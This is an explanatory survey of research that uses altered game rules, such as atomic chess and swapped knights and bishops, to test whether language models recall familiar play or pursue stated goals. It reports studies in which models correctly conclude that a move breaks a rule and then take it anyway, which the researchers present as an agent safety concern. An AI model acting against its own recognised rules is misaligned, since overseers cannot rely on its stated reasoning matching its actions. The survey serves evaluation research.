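# Altered Rules of Familiar Games as Tests of Recall and Goal-Directed Play in Language Models

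## What changing the rules of a known game can show

Researchers often test language models on games such as chess, tic-tac-toe and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. Games are convenient tests because the rules are fixed, the objective is clear, and a program can usually distinguish good moves from bad ones. But language models learn to predict text from very large collections of it, and all three games are common in those collections, so a model that plays well may be repeating what it was trained on. Researchers therefore change a rule, the objective, the starting position or the board, explain the change in the prompt (the text that the model receives), and check whether the model still plays well. The *default game* is the familiar version, with its usual rules, objective, starting position and board. A *rule variant* is a version that changes one of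 these.

### Why good play leaves the question open

Tic-tac-toe is the extreme case because it has only 765 positions, counting rotations and reflections of the board as the same position. A lookup table with one good move for each would never lose, and nobody could tell from its moves alone that it wasn't working out every line.

Chess has too many positions for such a table. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) puts the number of legal positions at roughly 10^43, and new positions often arise after only a few moves. But the same paper points out that many positions missing from every database still resemble familiar ones closely enough for a model to manage with known patterns. In October 2025, the free chess website Lichess offered about 7.14 billion rated games of standard chess for download,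 so there is plenty of material to draw patterns from. Quite small networks can do well on such material. In *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), a chess network trained only on puzzle positions solved 81.7% of the test puzzles. That figure measures how good the moves are, but it is compatible with almost any explanation of how the network found them.

### Recall and goal-directed play

*Recall* means choosing a move because it followed similar positions in training. *Goal-directed play* means choosing a move because it helps achieve the stated objective under the current rules. The same move can fall under either definition, since both concern the reason for choosing it.

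Psychologists have worked for decades on how to tell habits from goal-directed actions. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, call an action goal-directed if it responds both to changes in what it causes and to changes in how much the result is worth. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food and the experimenter then spoils the food. If the rat keeps pressing, it fails the second test, and psychologists traditionally conclude that the pressing has become a habit, a response tied to the sight of the lever. Rule variants apply the same two tests to a model. A new rule for captures changes what a move causes, and a new winning condition changes what the result is worth. However, the rat learns about the change by experience, while the model usually gets it as an instruction, so the model can also fail by mishandling the instruction.

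Pleiss and colleagues instead define memorization as accurate performance on inputs like those in training, and generalization as accurate performance on inputs unlike them. Researchers can measure both, at least roughly, without knowing why a model chose its answers. But under these definitions, a model that calculated its moves in a famous opening would still get credit for memorization.

A system can combine recall with goal-directed play. Balleine and Dezfouli describe experiments in which people's choices show a mixture of planning and habit. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 eleven tasks under usual and altered conditions. On most altered tasks, the models beat chance but did clearly worse than on the originals, so the researchers treated reasoning and reciting as ends of a continuum. A single move could also involve both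 if recall supplied two or three candidates and the system then chose one by checking their consequences.

Goal-directed play also differs from strong play, since a beginner can try to win, miscalculate and lose. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how far models use the capabilities they have towards a given goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than a missing goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues more generally that inferring goals from behaviour is problematic because behavioural measures inherit their designers' assumptions about goals and agents. This problem is probably milder in a game, because the prompt states the objective.

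### Five kinds of change

Wu and colleagues treat a task as a function that turns an input into a correct answer under some set of conditions, and their test is to change those conditions. If the task stays about equally hard, a model with a general procedure should do about as well as before, while a model whose procedure fits only the usual conditions should do worse. What should get worse depends on whether the experimenter changes how the pieces act, what counts as winning, the starting position, the shape of the board, or only the names and symbols.

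In atomic chess, a capture sets off an explosion that removes both pieces involved and everything on the neighbouring squares except pawns. A player relying on recall should keep making captures that are strong in standard chess, including some that blow up the player's own king. A goal-directed player should abandon those captures but keep the many standard moves that the explosions don't affect, so the two may well choose the same move in most positions. *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* (Co and Konuganti, 2026) reports this difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The effect of the old rules was hidden until the researchers selected *conflict positions*, in which the best move in standard chess is a bad move in atomic chess.

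Changing what counts as winning can give a cleaner test, because the legal moves may stay the same. If three in a row loses at tic-tac-toe, a player who relies on recall will keep completing rows and should do worse than someone moving at random. A goal-directed player can make the same calculation with wins and losses swapped. Real variants rarely change only the goal. In antichess a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces, but the rules in Lichess' *Rated Games Dataset* also make captures compulsory and remove the king's special status, so a drop in performance could come from any of the three changes.

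A new starting position, as in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, leaves the objective and nearly all the rules unchanged. A player who calculates loses only the benefit of opening knowledge. A player who relies on recall should have more trouble, especially in the first moves, and less as exchanges make the board look ordinary again. However, individual errors are hard to trace to recall, because a position that never occurs in the default game usually has no remembered best move to compare the mistake with.

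Changing the board's shape undermines advice that depends on particular squares. "Take the centre" means little on a four-by-four grid, which has no central cell. A model relying on recall should follow such advice anyway. But a bigger board also gives a goal-directed player more to work out, so some decline is likely in either case. One remedy is to transform the board in ways that keep the difficulty constant. Arghal and colleagues rotated and mirrored the mazes that GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, had to cross, and found no significant change in its performance. This is good evidence that the model's performance did not depend on the layout as such. It is weaker evidence about famous games, because the mazes were randomly generated and the model presumably had no remembered solutions to them.

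The last kind of change produces a *disguised game*, which has the same possible moves and outcomes as a known game but different names or symbols. In one example, two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers can be arranged in a magic square, where every line sums to 15. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) used this game to test whether models' errors came from imperfect recall of familiar positions. If a model relies on recall that depends on the usual symbols, it should play much worse in the disguised game, while a model that plays towards the goal should play almost as well as before. However, playing equally well doesn't prove that a model is pursuing the goal, because, as Wu and colleagues note, it may translate a superficial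 change back into the familiar version and recall the answer from there.

### A reversed game of tic-tac-toe

The cells are numbered 1 to 9, row by row. X holds 1, 2 and 6, O holds 4, 8 and 9, and it is X's turn.

```
1 2 3        X X .
4 5 6        O . X
7 8 9        . O O
```

Three cells are free. With best replies by O, they lead to these results:

| X plays | Default game | Three in a row loses |
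|---|---|---|
| 3 | X completes 1-2-3 and wins. | X completes 1-2-3 and loses. |
| 5 | O takes 7, completes 7-8-9 and wins. | O avoids 7, which would complete 7-8-9, and takes 3. X takes 7. Nobody has a row: a draw. |
| 7 | O takes 3 to stop 1-2-3. X takes 5. Nobody has a row: a draw. | O takes 5. Only 3 remains, so X completes 1-2-3 and loses. |

This is a conflict position. The move that wins the default game, 3, now loses, and the only move that loses the default game is the only one that saves X in the reversed game. If X plays 3 in the reversed game, it makes a *default-game error*, a mistake under the changed rules that would have been the best move in the default game.

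The mistake at 7 is harder to interpret. X may have understood the new objective and avoided completing a row immediately, but failed to see that O could leave 3 as the last free cell. That would be shallow goal-directed play. But a player of ordinary tic-tac-toe would also choose 7, to block O's row, which is a mistake here because completing that row would lose O the game. A single move can't show which explanation is right. A single 3 doesn't prove recall either, since a player choosing at random would pick it one time in three. A statistical comparison of the kinds of error over many positions helps.

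### Other explanations of a drop

Four rival explanations come up again and again:

- The variant may simply be harder, in that it takes more steps or more careful calculation to play well.
- The model may have misunderstood the rule, which researchers try to detect with a *comprehension check*, a separate and simpler question about the changed rule.
- It may have misread the board and chosen a sensible move for a position that isn't there.
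- Some variants may already be in the training data, so that a small drop on one and a large drop on another reflect how often each appeared.

People can also misunderstand a changed rule. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) had 107 students press keys for rewards and then turned one reward into a monetary loss. Students who kept pressing for it seemed to be acting out of habit, but this behaviour was more common among those who had misunderstood the instructions about the change.

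Good play in a published variant could itself be recall, because variants are rare in training data only compared with standard games. Lichess has 25.3 million games of atomic chess, roughly one for every 280 standard games, and more than 36 million games of antichess. Wu and colleagues may have seen the same effect in arithmetic, where all four of their models added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11.

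### Notation and measures in chess experiments

Chess experiments often give the model a position in FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation), a one-line text code. The usual starting position is `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`. The code lists the board row by row from Black's side, with capitals for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. It then gives the side to move, the castling rights, any target square for the special pawn capture called *en passant*, and two move counters. The model has to reconstruct the board from this string, so it can get the position wrong before it considers any move.

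To grade a move, researchers use an engine such as Stockfish, a chess program of superhuman strength. It rates positions in centipawns, hundredths of the value of a pawn. *Centipawn loss* is the amount by which a move worsens the rating for the player who makes it. Pleiss and colleagues compute it as

min(max(0, rating before − rating after), 1000)

so that it never falls below 0 or exceeds 1,000. By their rough guide, a loss under 10 is as good as the engine's own choice, 50 to 100 is a noticeable mistake, and anything far above 100 is a blunder. They also score an illegal move at 1,000, the same as getting checkmated. An average loss can therefore be high because a model plays badly or because it breaks the rules, and one needs the *legal-move rate*, the share of its moves that the rules allow, to know which. This is no small detail: *LLM CHESS* (2025) lists models that never completed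 a game and always lost through failures to follow instructions.

Lichess has a complaint about centipawns. Losing 300 of them in an equal position is a disaster, while losing 300 in a position that is already won hardly matters. It therefore converts a rating of *c* centipawns into an estimated chance of winning, using results from games between strong players:

Win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × *c*))

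*Win% loss* is the fall in this number, in percentage points. A move that takes a player from 0 to −300 centipawns loses about 25 points, while one that takes a player from +1,000 to +700 loses under 5. This difference is why Pleiss and colleagues prefer centipawns, which still separate better from worse moves when one side is far ahead. Each measure suits its purpose, but the two can rank the same mistakes differently.

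Elo rates a player as a whole, based on game results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the available points, and one rated 200 points above should score about 76%, with a draw counting as half a point. Ratings are comparable only within one pool of players, so a model's Elo from games against a particular engine does not translate directly into a human tournament rating.

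Finally, the *random-move baseline* is the score of a player who picks uniformly at random among the legal moves. It represents someone who knows the rules of chess and nothing else. A model can score below it because the model may make illegal moves, which the random player never does.

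## Chess openings with knights and bishops swapped

Wu and colleagues published eleven altered tasks in July 2023 that gave the method its usual form for language models. In the chess task, the knights and bishops trade starting squares but keep their usual moves, and the model judges whether a short opening is legal. *Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026) points out that if the pieces traded moves as well, the result would be ordinary chess with the names "knight" and "bishop" exchanged.

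```
          a b c d e f g h
Normal    R N B Q K B N R
Swapped   R B N Q K N B R
```

Here N stands for a knight and B for a bishop. The swapped row is one of the starting positions of Chess960, so it may appear in the models' training data, though surely far less often than the normal one.

### The same moves on two boards

Each opening consists of two moves by White and two by Black. One prompt for the normal board gives the opening "1. e4 e6 2. Be2 Bc5", in which every move is legal. Both players advance the pawn in front of the king, then White's bishop goes from f1 to e2 and Black's from f8 to c5.

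The corresponding prompt for the swapped board gives "1. e4 e6 2. Nfe2 Nc5". The pieces travel between the same squares as before, but the ones on f1 and f8 are now knights. (The "f" in "Nfe2" means that the knight comes from the f-file.) A knight moves two squares in one direction and one to the side, so from f1 it can jump to e3 or g3 but not to e2, and the opening is illegal. Moving from f1 to g3 is legal on the swapped board but not on the normal one, where the piece on f1 is a bishop.

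Wu and colleagues used a program to generate 400 openings, 200 legal only on the normal board and 200 legal only on the swapped one. A model that always answers "yes", or always "no", therefore scores 50% on either board. The set also excludes openings that are legal on both boards, such as four pawn moves, because a model could get these right without noticing the swap.

The balance makes 50% the baseline, but a score of 50% doesn't show why a model failed. If the other prompts follow the pattern of the pair above, a model that forgets the swap will reject "Nfe2" because no knight normally starts on the f-file, and "Ng3" because neither knight can normally get there on the second move. Only the first answer is right. Such a model would thus say "no" to most openings and score about 50%, the same as a model that understands the swap but guesses.

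### The comprehension check

Wu and colleagues pair each task with a comprehension check. The check's correct answer must differ between the usual and changed conditions, because otherwise a model could pass while ignoring the change. For chess, they ask where the knights and bishops start. After the swap, for example, White's bishops start on b1 and g1 instead of c1 and f1.

Only eight pieces are involved, so the researchers collected 15 answers about each, for a total of 120. These answers are not independent, because a model that misplaces a piece once will probably misplace it most of the time.

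The models were the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3, and the second-largest version of PaLM-2. Each answered with and without the added instruction to think step by step. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model (2023) | Step by step? | Openings, normal board | Openings, swapped board | Check, swapped board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 73.8 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
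| GPT-4 | Yes | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 60.1 | 54.4 | 90.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 60.2 | 48.9 | 93.3 |
| Claude | No | 59.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude | Yes | 60.2 | 50.4 | 100.0 |
| PaLM-2 | No | 48.0 | 51.5 | 23.3 |
| PaLM-2 | Yes | 48.5 | 51.2 | 23.3 |

On 400 yes-or-no questions, someone who guesses scores between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time. Every result on the swapped board falls in that range.

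Only GPT-4's score could fall much on the swapped board, because the other models were at or not far above chance even on the normal one. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's score by 14 points on the normal board and by less than 4 on the swapped one, so the gap between the boards grew. Yet GPT-4 located the swapped pieces without error, so it had evidently understood the sentence about the swap, at least well enough to answer a direct question about it. But a separate question can't show whether it kept using the new squares while it judged an opening.

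Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's score on the check of where the pieces stand from 50% to 100%, but its accuracy on the swapped openings barely changed. Knowing the piece positions was apparently not enough to do the task well. PaLM-2 failed the check and couldn't do the task on the normal board either, so its results aren't evidence about recall.

Nobody appears to have published results for this task on newer models, and the four in the table are long out of date. *LLM CHESS* found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were clearly better at ordinary chess than other models. Newer models would therefore probably do better on the normal board, but it is unknown whether they would still do worse with the pieces swapped, and by how much. Outside chess, small models still showed similar drops in 2025. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, the accuracy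 of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 74.8% to 41.2% on questions whose premises contradicted what it had learned.

### Legality without a goal

In this test, the model judges whether every move in an opening is legal. It doesn't choose moves or try to win, and according to the prompt, the opening need not be a good one. The correct answer is "yes" even for an opening that loses the queen for nothing, as long as each move is legal.

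A drop in score can therefore show that a model's grasp of the rules depends on the familiar arrangement, but it can't show a failure of goal-directed play. Similarly, a perfect score would show only that the model can tell which moves are legal. A player needs that ability to pursue any objective, but many people know how the pieces move and still play aimlessly. A test of goal pursuit has to make the model choose moves itself, as the atomic chess experiments do.

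### When the changed task needs another skill

A changed task may also demand something that the default task does not. One example is the card game SET, another of Wu and colleagues' tasks. Each card has a colour, a shape, a shading and a number, and three cards form a set if each attribute is either the same on all three or different on all three. GPT-4 saw two cards of a set and had to find the third among the cards on the table, which it did correctly every time. When the researchers reversed the rule for the number, so that exactly two of the three cards had to share it, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 61% with step-by-step reasoning and 21% without.

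The drop may reflect the model still applying the old rule, but some of it could come from the extra work the new rule requires. In the normal game, two cards completely determine the third, whereas the new rule usually leaves two candidates, and the solver has to check which of them is on the table.

The best-known dispute over this objection concerns letter-string puzzles. In one such puzzle, *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, and the solver has to change *i j k l* in the same way. Most people answer *i j k m*. The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu found in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 students on most types of these puzzles.

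Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, then changed the alphabet by moving between 2 and 20 letters or replacing the letters with symbols, and printed the new order in the prompt. People's accuracy stayed roughly constant across alphabets, while that of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell. Over all the puzzles, people averaged 75% and GPT-4 45%. Lewis and Mitchell borrowed the comprehension check as well. Asked for the next or previous letter in a new alphabet, GPT-4 was right at least 93% of the time for every kind of alphabet.

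Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. Their alphabet began *x y l k w b f z t n j*. If *x y l k* becomes *x y l b*, the last letter moves two places, so *b f z t* should become *b f z j*. A solver who can't reliably count places in an unfamiliar list may get this wrong even if they are good at analogies.

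The researchers tested this by giving a January 2024 version of GPT-4 the ability to write and run code. Without any hint, it used code to convert the letters into positions, and it then did about as well as people. For the 2025 journal version, Webb and colleagues added a control in which they told the same system not to run code. It got 22.5% right, against 21.7% for ordinary GPT-4, so the improvement came from the code. They also asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, and it was right only 10.8% of the time.

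This is strong evidence that trouble with counting caused much of the drop on these puzzles. It's less convincing for Lewis and Mitchell's puzzles, because many require only the next or previous letter, which GPT-4 could name. Counting also doesn't explain a later result in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), which used three-by-three grids of digits in which the solver fills in a missing entry. Moving the gap from its usual place in the bottom right corner cut GPT-4's accuracy from 81% to 48%, while people's accuracy went from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine positions.

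This task might also have a hidden demand, since a model that produces text from left to right may continue a pattern at its end more easily than it fills a gap in the middle. Lewis and Mitchell didn't test whether step-by-step reasoning would help. Webb and colleagues limit their conclusion to analogies and accept that models may rely on something like recall in other kinds of reasoning.

### How far the objection reaches in chess

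The objection is weaker for chess than for the letter puzzles. In the letter puzzles, the suspected weakness was counting through an unfamiliar list, and it showed up when the researchers tested it alone. The swapped board requires no such counting. Its obvious extra step is working out where the pieces start, which GPT-4 did perfectly when asked. The model might still have lost track of the new squares when it had to combine them with the movement rules over several moves.

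Wu and colleagues anticipated a version of the objection in one of their music tasks, which asks for a particular note of a famous tune in an unusual key. A musician might recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it, which takes an extra step. They reply that relying on this extra step may itself be a sign of overfitting to the usual key. Much the same is true of the swapped board. A program can check legal moves equally easily on either board, and the swapped one is harder only for a player who already knows the usual one.

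This is a good answer, but it supports only the modest conclusion that GPT-4 depended on the familiar starting position. GPT-4 could have checked every move, rather than reciting openings, and gone wrong by assuming that a bishop was still on f1. People might make the same mistake. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would also do worse under unfamiliar conditions if they had little time, but not necessarily if they had plenty of time to think and revise.

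An experiment like the one with code could separate these explanations. Researchers would test the same model with and without a program that tracks where every piece stands but doesn't judge whether moves are legal. If the program closed the gap between the boards, the model's difficulty was in tracking the position. Worked examples might also help. In Wu and colleagues' arithmetic task, 16 examples raised GPT-4's accuracy at adding in base 9 from 39% to 88%, still short of its nearly perfect score in base 10. The chess prompts contained no examples, so the results on the swapped board may understate what GPT-4 could do with them.

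### Inferring unusual rules from play

In all these tests the model is told the changed rule. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, withheld it. They wrote 225 transcripts of chess-like games, typically 10 to 12 moves long, on boards of varying size, and asked eight models to infer how each piece moved. Some pieces followed ordinary rules, and others had invented ones, such as going any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On one of the invented rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55–65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25% of the time. Roughly half of the reasoning models' errors in chess came from forcing arithmetic onto the moves. Prompts that imposed a fixed procedure, supplied worked examples and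 capped the length of the answer improved the results, so the poor scores were partly due to how the models approached the task. The comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also uneven, because the DeepSeek-R1 tested was a 32-billion-parameter version, far smaller than DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-4o, one of the models tested, judged whether each answer matched the true rule. Most importantly, a model can fail this test without falling back on the standard rules, because a dozen moves may not reveal enough to infer the invented ones.

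## Atomic chess: positions where the usual best move is a blunder

In atomic chess, the model has to choose a move, and the wrong move can lose the game. The board, the pieces and the notation are the same as in standard chess, but each capture removes both pieces involved and everything around the capture square except pawns. Lichess' *Atomic* adds two rules about kings:

- Players may not blow up their own king. A king can therefore never capture, since the explosion would remove it too.
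- Blowing up the opponent's king wins immediately, even for a player who is in check. Checkmate still wins as well.

Players may not blow up their own king, so some ordinary captures are illegal. If White's knight lands next to Black's king, for example, Black can't capture it, because the explosion would destroy Black's king. A model that fails to account for explosions can therefore make illegal moves as well as bad ones.

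### A routine capture that loses at once

Suppose that each player begins by moving a central pawn two squares: 1. e4 d5. White can now take Black's pawn.

```
   White to move             After 2. exd5 Qxd2
8  r n b q k b n r        8  r n b . k b n r
7  p p p . p p p p        7  p p p . p p p p
6  . . . . . . . .        6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . p . . . .        5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . . . P . . .        4  . . . . . . . .
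3  . . . . . . . .        3  . . . . . . . .
2  P P P P . P P P        2  P P P . . P P P
1  R N B Q K B N R        1  R N . . . B N R
   a b c d e f g h           a b c d e f g h
```

After 1. e4 d5 in standard chess, White's best move is 2. exd5, and Black usually takes back with the queen. In atomic chess, 2. exd5 removes both pawns, which clears the d-file between Black's queen on d8 and White's pawn on d2. The queen then takes that pawn, and the explosion removes White's bishop, queen and king, so Black wins. White can avoid this by playing 2. e5, which leaves Black's pawn on d5 blocking the queen.

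If White's chances were even beforehand, the capture lowers White's Win% by about 50 percentage points. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) counts any loss of 10 points or more as a blunder.

People make this mistake too. Lichess' *Games Datasets* includes two rated games from 11 January 2015, started less than 15 minutes apart, in which two players lost to the same opponent in exactly these moves.

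Other conflict positions require more foresight. After 1. Nf3, the reply 1... d5 is among the best in standard chess, but in atomic chess it loses by force. White plays 2. Ne5 and threatens to take the pawn on f7, next to Black's king. If Black moves that pawn to f6, the knight goes to d7, where Black cannot legally take it. It then captures the bishop on f8, which blows up the king. Black has to look three white moves ahead to see all of this, whereas the first trap requires looking only one reply ahead. A model that falls into this trap may therefore not have calculated far enough.

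### 200 positions under two sets of rules

Co and Konuganti built a test entirely from conflict positions and presented it in several workshop papers at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. The papers interpret the results differently but report the same ratios, so they amount to one experiment, not several.

The researchers took 100 positions from standard games on Lichess and 100 from atomic games. In every position, the best move under standard rules is a severe blunder under atomic rules. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two leading models of early 2026, chose moves in each position under both sets of rules. Their mean Win% loss was 2.1 to 4.6 times as high under atomic rules as under standard rules.

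Testing the same position under both standard and atomic rules largely removes misreading the board as an explanation for differences in performance, because a model that misreads a FEN will tend to misread it under both sets of rules. The control is imperfect because overlooking a piece next to a capture matters more in atomic chess, where the explosion can remove that piece.

The researchers also tested the models without stating the rule, and performance collapsed. We would expect this, because a player who doesn't know about explosions has no reason to avoid them. But it shows that the models used the rule when they had it, rather than simply continuing to play standard chess.

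More reasoning reduced the atomic losses but didn't close the gap. In the test with swapped knights and bishops, step-by-step reasoning had widened the gap because it helped GPT-4 mainly on the normal board. In atomic chess, at least some of the extra reasoning evidently went into the changed rule. But the improvement doesn't show whether the problem is recall or difficulty, because more time would help both a player who has to override a remembered move and one who has no such habit but finds explosions hard to calculate.

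*Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, by Co and Konuganti, estimates the uncertainty with stratified bootstrap intervals. The method resamples the test positions many times, keeping the mix of groups fixed, and recomputes the ratio each time. The spread shows how much the ratio depends on the particular positions in the test, but not whether the way of selecting them favours one result.

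A ratio also doesn't show how well a model plays. If one model loses 4 points of Win% per move under standard rules and 18.4 under atomic rules, while another loses 20 and 42, the second has the lower ratio (2.1 against 4.6) but plays far worse in both games. Models do differ greatly at ordinary chess. *Game Arena* (2026) had models play each other and reported an Elo of 236 for Claude Opus 4.5, the version before the one in the atomic test, and 525 for GPT-5 mini.

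Newer models are much stronger at ordinary chess. ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* puts a November 2026 version of Google's Gemini 4 at 2,243, based on only 13 games, with a 95% interval of 2,038 to 2,449. The two ratings given earlier come from a different pool. If such a model improved at both games, but more at standard than at atomic chess, its ratio would rise.

### Refuted moves that the model plays anyway

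Co and Konuganti also read the models' written reasoning. They repeatedly found a pattern they call *unpropagated refutation*, in which a model correctly works out that a move fails under atomic rules and then plays it anyway. In the first position above, a model would write that 2. exd5 opens the file and lets Black's queen blow up the king, and then give 2. exd5 as its answer.

This is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the rule, because the model has just applied it correctly. In *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti describe the same behaviour when the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) contains the rule word for word. The model reasons that a move is bad, then submits it through a tool call, a structured command to another program. Co and Konuganti regard this as a safety problem for AI agents in general, because an agent might also recognise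 that an action breaks a rule and take it anyway.

The paper on memorization presents the pattern as evidence of "policy-level memorization", meaning that the model has memorized a way of choosing moves and not just particular texts. Co and Konuganti, in *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, instead attribute it to a failure to combine correct steps into a decision.

Both interpretations could be true of the same model. Recall would explain why the model came up with a familiar capture, and a failure to act on its own conclusion would explain why it played the capture despite the refutation.

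A chess agent in *Agent Plasticity* (2026) had both problems, and in its case they are easy to inspect. The agent, based on GPT-5.5, kept notes and code that it revised as it gained experience. From the fifth checkpoint on, these included a rule against an early knight capture on e5 if the opponent could recapture. At the twentieth checkpoint, the agent still made this capture because its opening book, a fixed list of prepared moves, supplied the move before the checks ran. The capture worsened its position by 263 centipawns, and it lost the game. But the book and the checks were separate pieces of software, and nobody has shown that a language model contains anything similar.

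There is also some evidence that models play refuted moves in games with ordinary rules. *D-Skill* (2026) warns chess agents against committing to a move after their own analysis has concluded that it loses material. It tells them to treat such a move as ruled out and either consider another or check the refutation again with a tool. This warning doesn't show how often models make the mistake. But if they played refuted moves as often in standard chess as in atomic chess, including moves that were never good, then playing them in atomic chess would be weak evidence of recall.

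Researchers could therefore compare how often a model plays a move it has already refuted under each set of rules. Under atomic rules, they could also compare refuted moves that are best in standard chess with refuted moves that are not. If recall is the cause, the model should return mainly to the standard best move. A model that generally fails to act on its conclusions should show no such preference, provided that it considered and refuted both kinds of move equally clearly.

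They would also need to check which other moves the model considered. If it judged all of them to be losing, playing one might still be sensible, even if that judgment was wrong. The evidence against goal-directed play is much stronger if the model had identified a safe move and still chose the losing one.

A strange move can also have a cause unrelated to chess. Another agent in *Agent Plasticity*, based on GPT-5.6 Luna, was allowed 64 model calls per game and sometimes lost because it ran out. It wrote itself a note to copy the first move in the list of legal moves, and at the twentieth checkpoint, 65% of its moves in the test games were the first listed. In one game, this made it give away a knight by capturing on h7, which looks like a beginner's premature attack.

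The written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of how the model chose, because the refutation may have had little to do with the process that produced the final move. Still, a model that writes "this loses" and then plays the move has failed to act on information it had. This is good evidence that its play was not goal-directed at that moment, but weaker evidence that it was recalling a move.

### What a random player would lose

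The effect was not visible in positions that the researchers had not selected for conflict. This is evidence against a simpler explanation for the higher losses, that every kind of mistake may be more serious in atomic chess because a single explosion can end the game. If all mistakes were much more serious, a difference should have appeared in those positions as well.

However, the selection may favour positions that are especially dangerous under atomic rules. A move can be a severe blunder only if the player has a lot of Win% to lose, so every test position allows a large loss under atomic rules. The criterion doesn't guarantee that a large loss is also possible under standard rules. In a position from an atomic game, one side might be so far ahead by standard evaluation that even a bad move barely lowers its Win%. Any player who makes mistakes could then lose more Win% under atomic rules,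 with or without recall.

A random-move baseline for the same 200 positions under both sets of rules would help to measure this. The following numbers are invented:

| Mean Win% loss | Standard rules | Atomic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6 | 18 |
| Random player, first case | 24 | 24 |
| Random player, second case | 12 | 36 |

In both cases, the model's loss is three times as high under atomic rules. In the first case, its loss rises from 25% to 75% of the random player's, so the model has lost most of its advantage over random play. In the second, its loss is 50% of the random player's under both sets of rules, so it triples only because mistakes in these positions are more damaging under atomic rules.

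*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) uses a related measure to study human chess players. The *blunder potential* of a position is the probability that a random legal move is a blunder. The data included 24.6 million decisions from fast online games and 880,000 from top-level tournaments, all in positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the result of every move. The difficulty of the position predicted errors much better than the player's rating or the time available. A comparison between two sets of rules could therefore mislead badly if the positions were more difficult under one of them.

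The two openings above show how much this can vary. After 1. e4 d5, White has 31 legal moves, and only 2. exd5 allows Black to win on the next move. A random player would choose it about 3% of the time, so a model that chose it regularly would clearly not be playing at random. After 1. Nf3, Black has 20 legal replies. According to atomic opening theory, only three of them (1... f6, 1... e5 and 1... d6) keep the game roughly equal. A random player would choose one of the other 17 replies 85% of the time, so a single default-game error here, such as 1... d5, would be poor evidence of recall.

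The random player is still a crude baseline, because a chess player who has forgotten about explosions makes very different mistakes from one who moves at random. A more direct control would be a set of atomic positions where the blunders are equally serious but look unattractive in standard chess. If the models did well there and badly in the conflict positions, the likely reason would be that they favor moves that are good in standard chess.

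Some of the losses might also come from poor judgement in positions where nothing is about to explode. In *EngineLab*, Gu and Yuan created chess players with different strategic priorities and had them compete in seven variants. Of 11 strategic features, six helped in some games and hurt in others. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, predicted the ranking of the features from descriptions of the rules, its rankings had a correlation of only 0.08 with the measured ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the average result of guessing. Gu and Yuan blame overgeneralisation from standard games, but a model with no idea which features mattered would have scored about the same. In either case, a model can understand how the pieces move under new rules without knowing which positions are good.

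### From the hardest positions to whole games

Co and Konuganti treat the degree of conflict between the two games as an adjustable setting, which they call *variant divergence*. Adjusting it lets them test worst-case rather than average performance, so their ratios don't estimate how much worse the models play atomic chess overall.

The average depends on how common conflict positions are. If *q* is their share of all positions, then

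average gap = *q* × (gap in conflict positions) + (1 − *q*) × (gap in other positions)

If 5% of positions are conflict positions, and the models lose 20 points more under atomic rules in these but show no difference elsewhere, the average gap is only 1 point, which a test with a few hundred positions could easily miss. This would explain why the effect was hidden without selection. But the effect would also be hidden if the selection picked out positions where atomic mistakes are unusually damaging, so its absence without selection doesn't show which explanation is right.

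A small average gap can still matter, because a single explosion can decide a game. With the same invented share of 5%, a player who makes 30 moves would meet one or two conflict positions per game. Some of these positions come very early, as in the two openings. Full games would measure the effect of the gap better than isolated positions, although a game that ends in a blunder on move two gives no information about the rest of the model's play.

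### A variant with its own players

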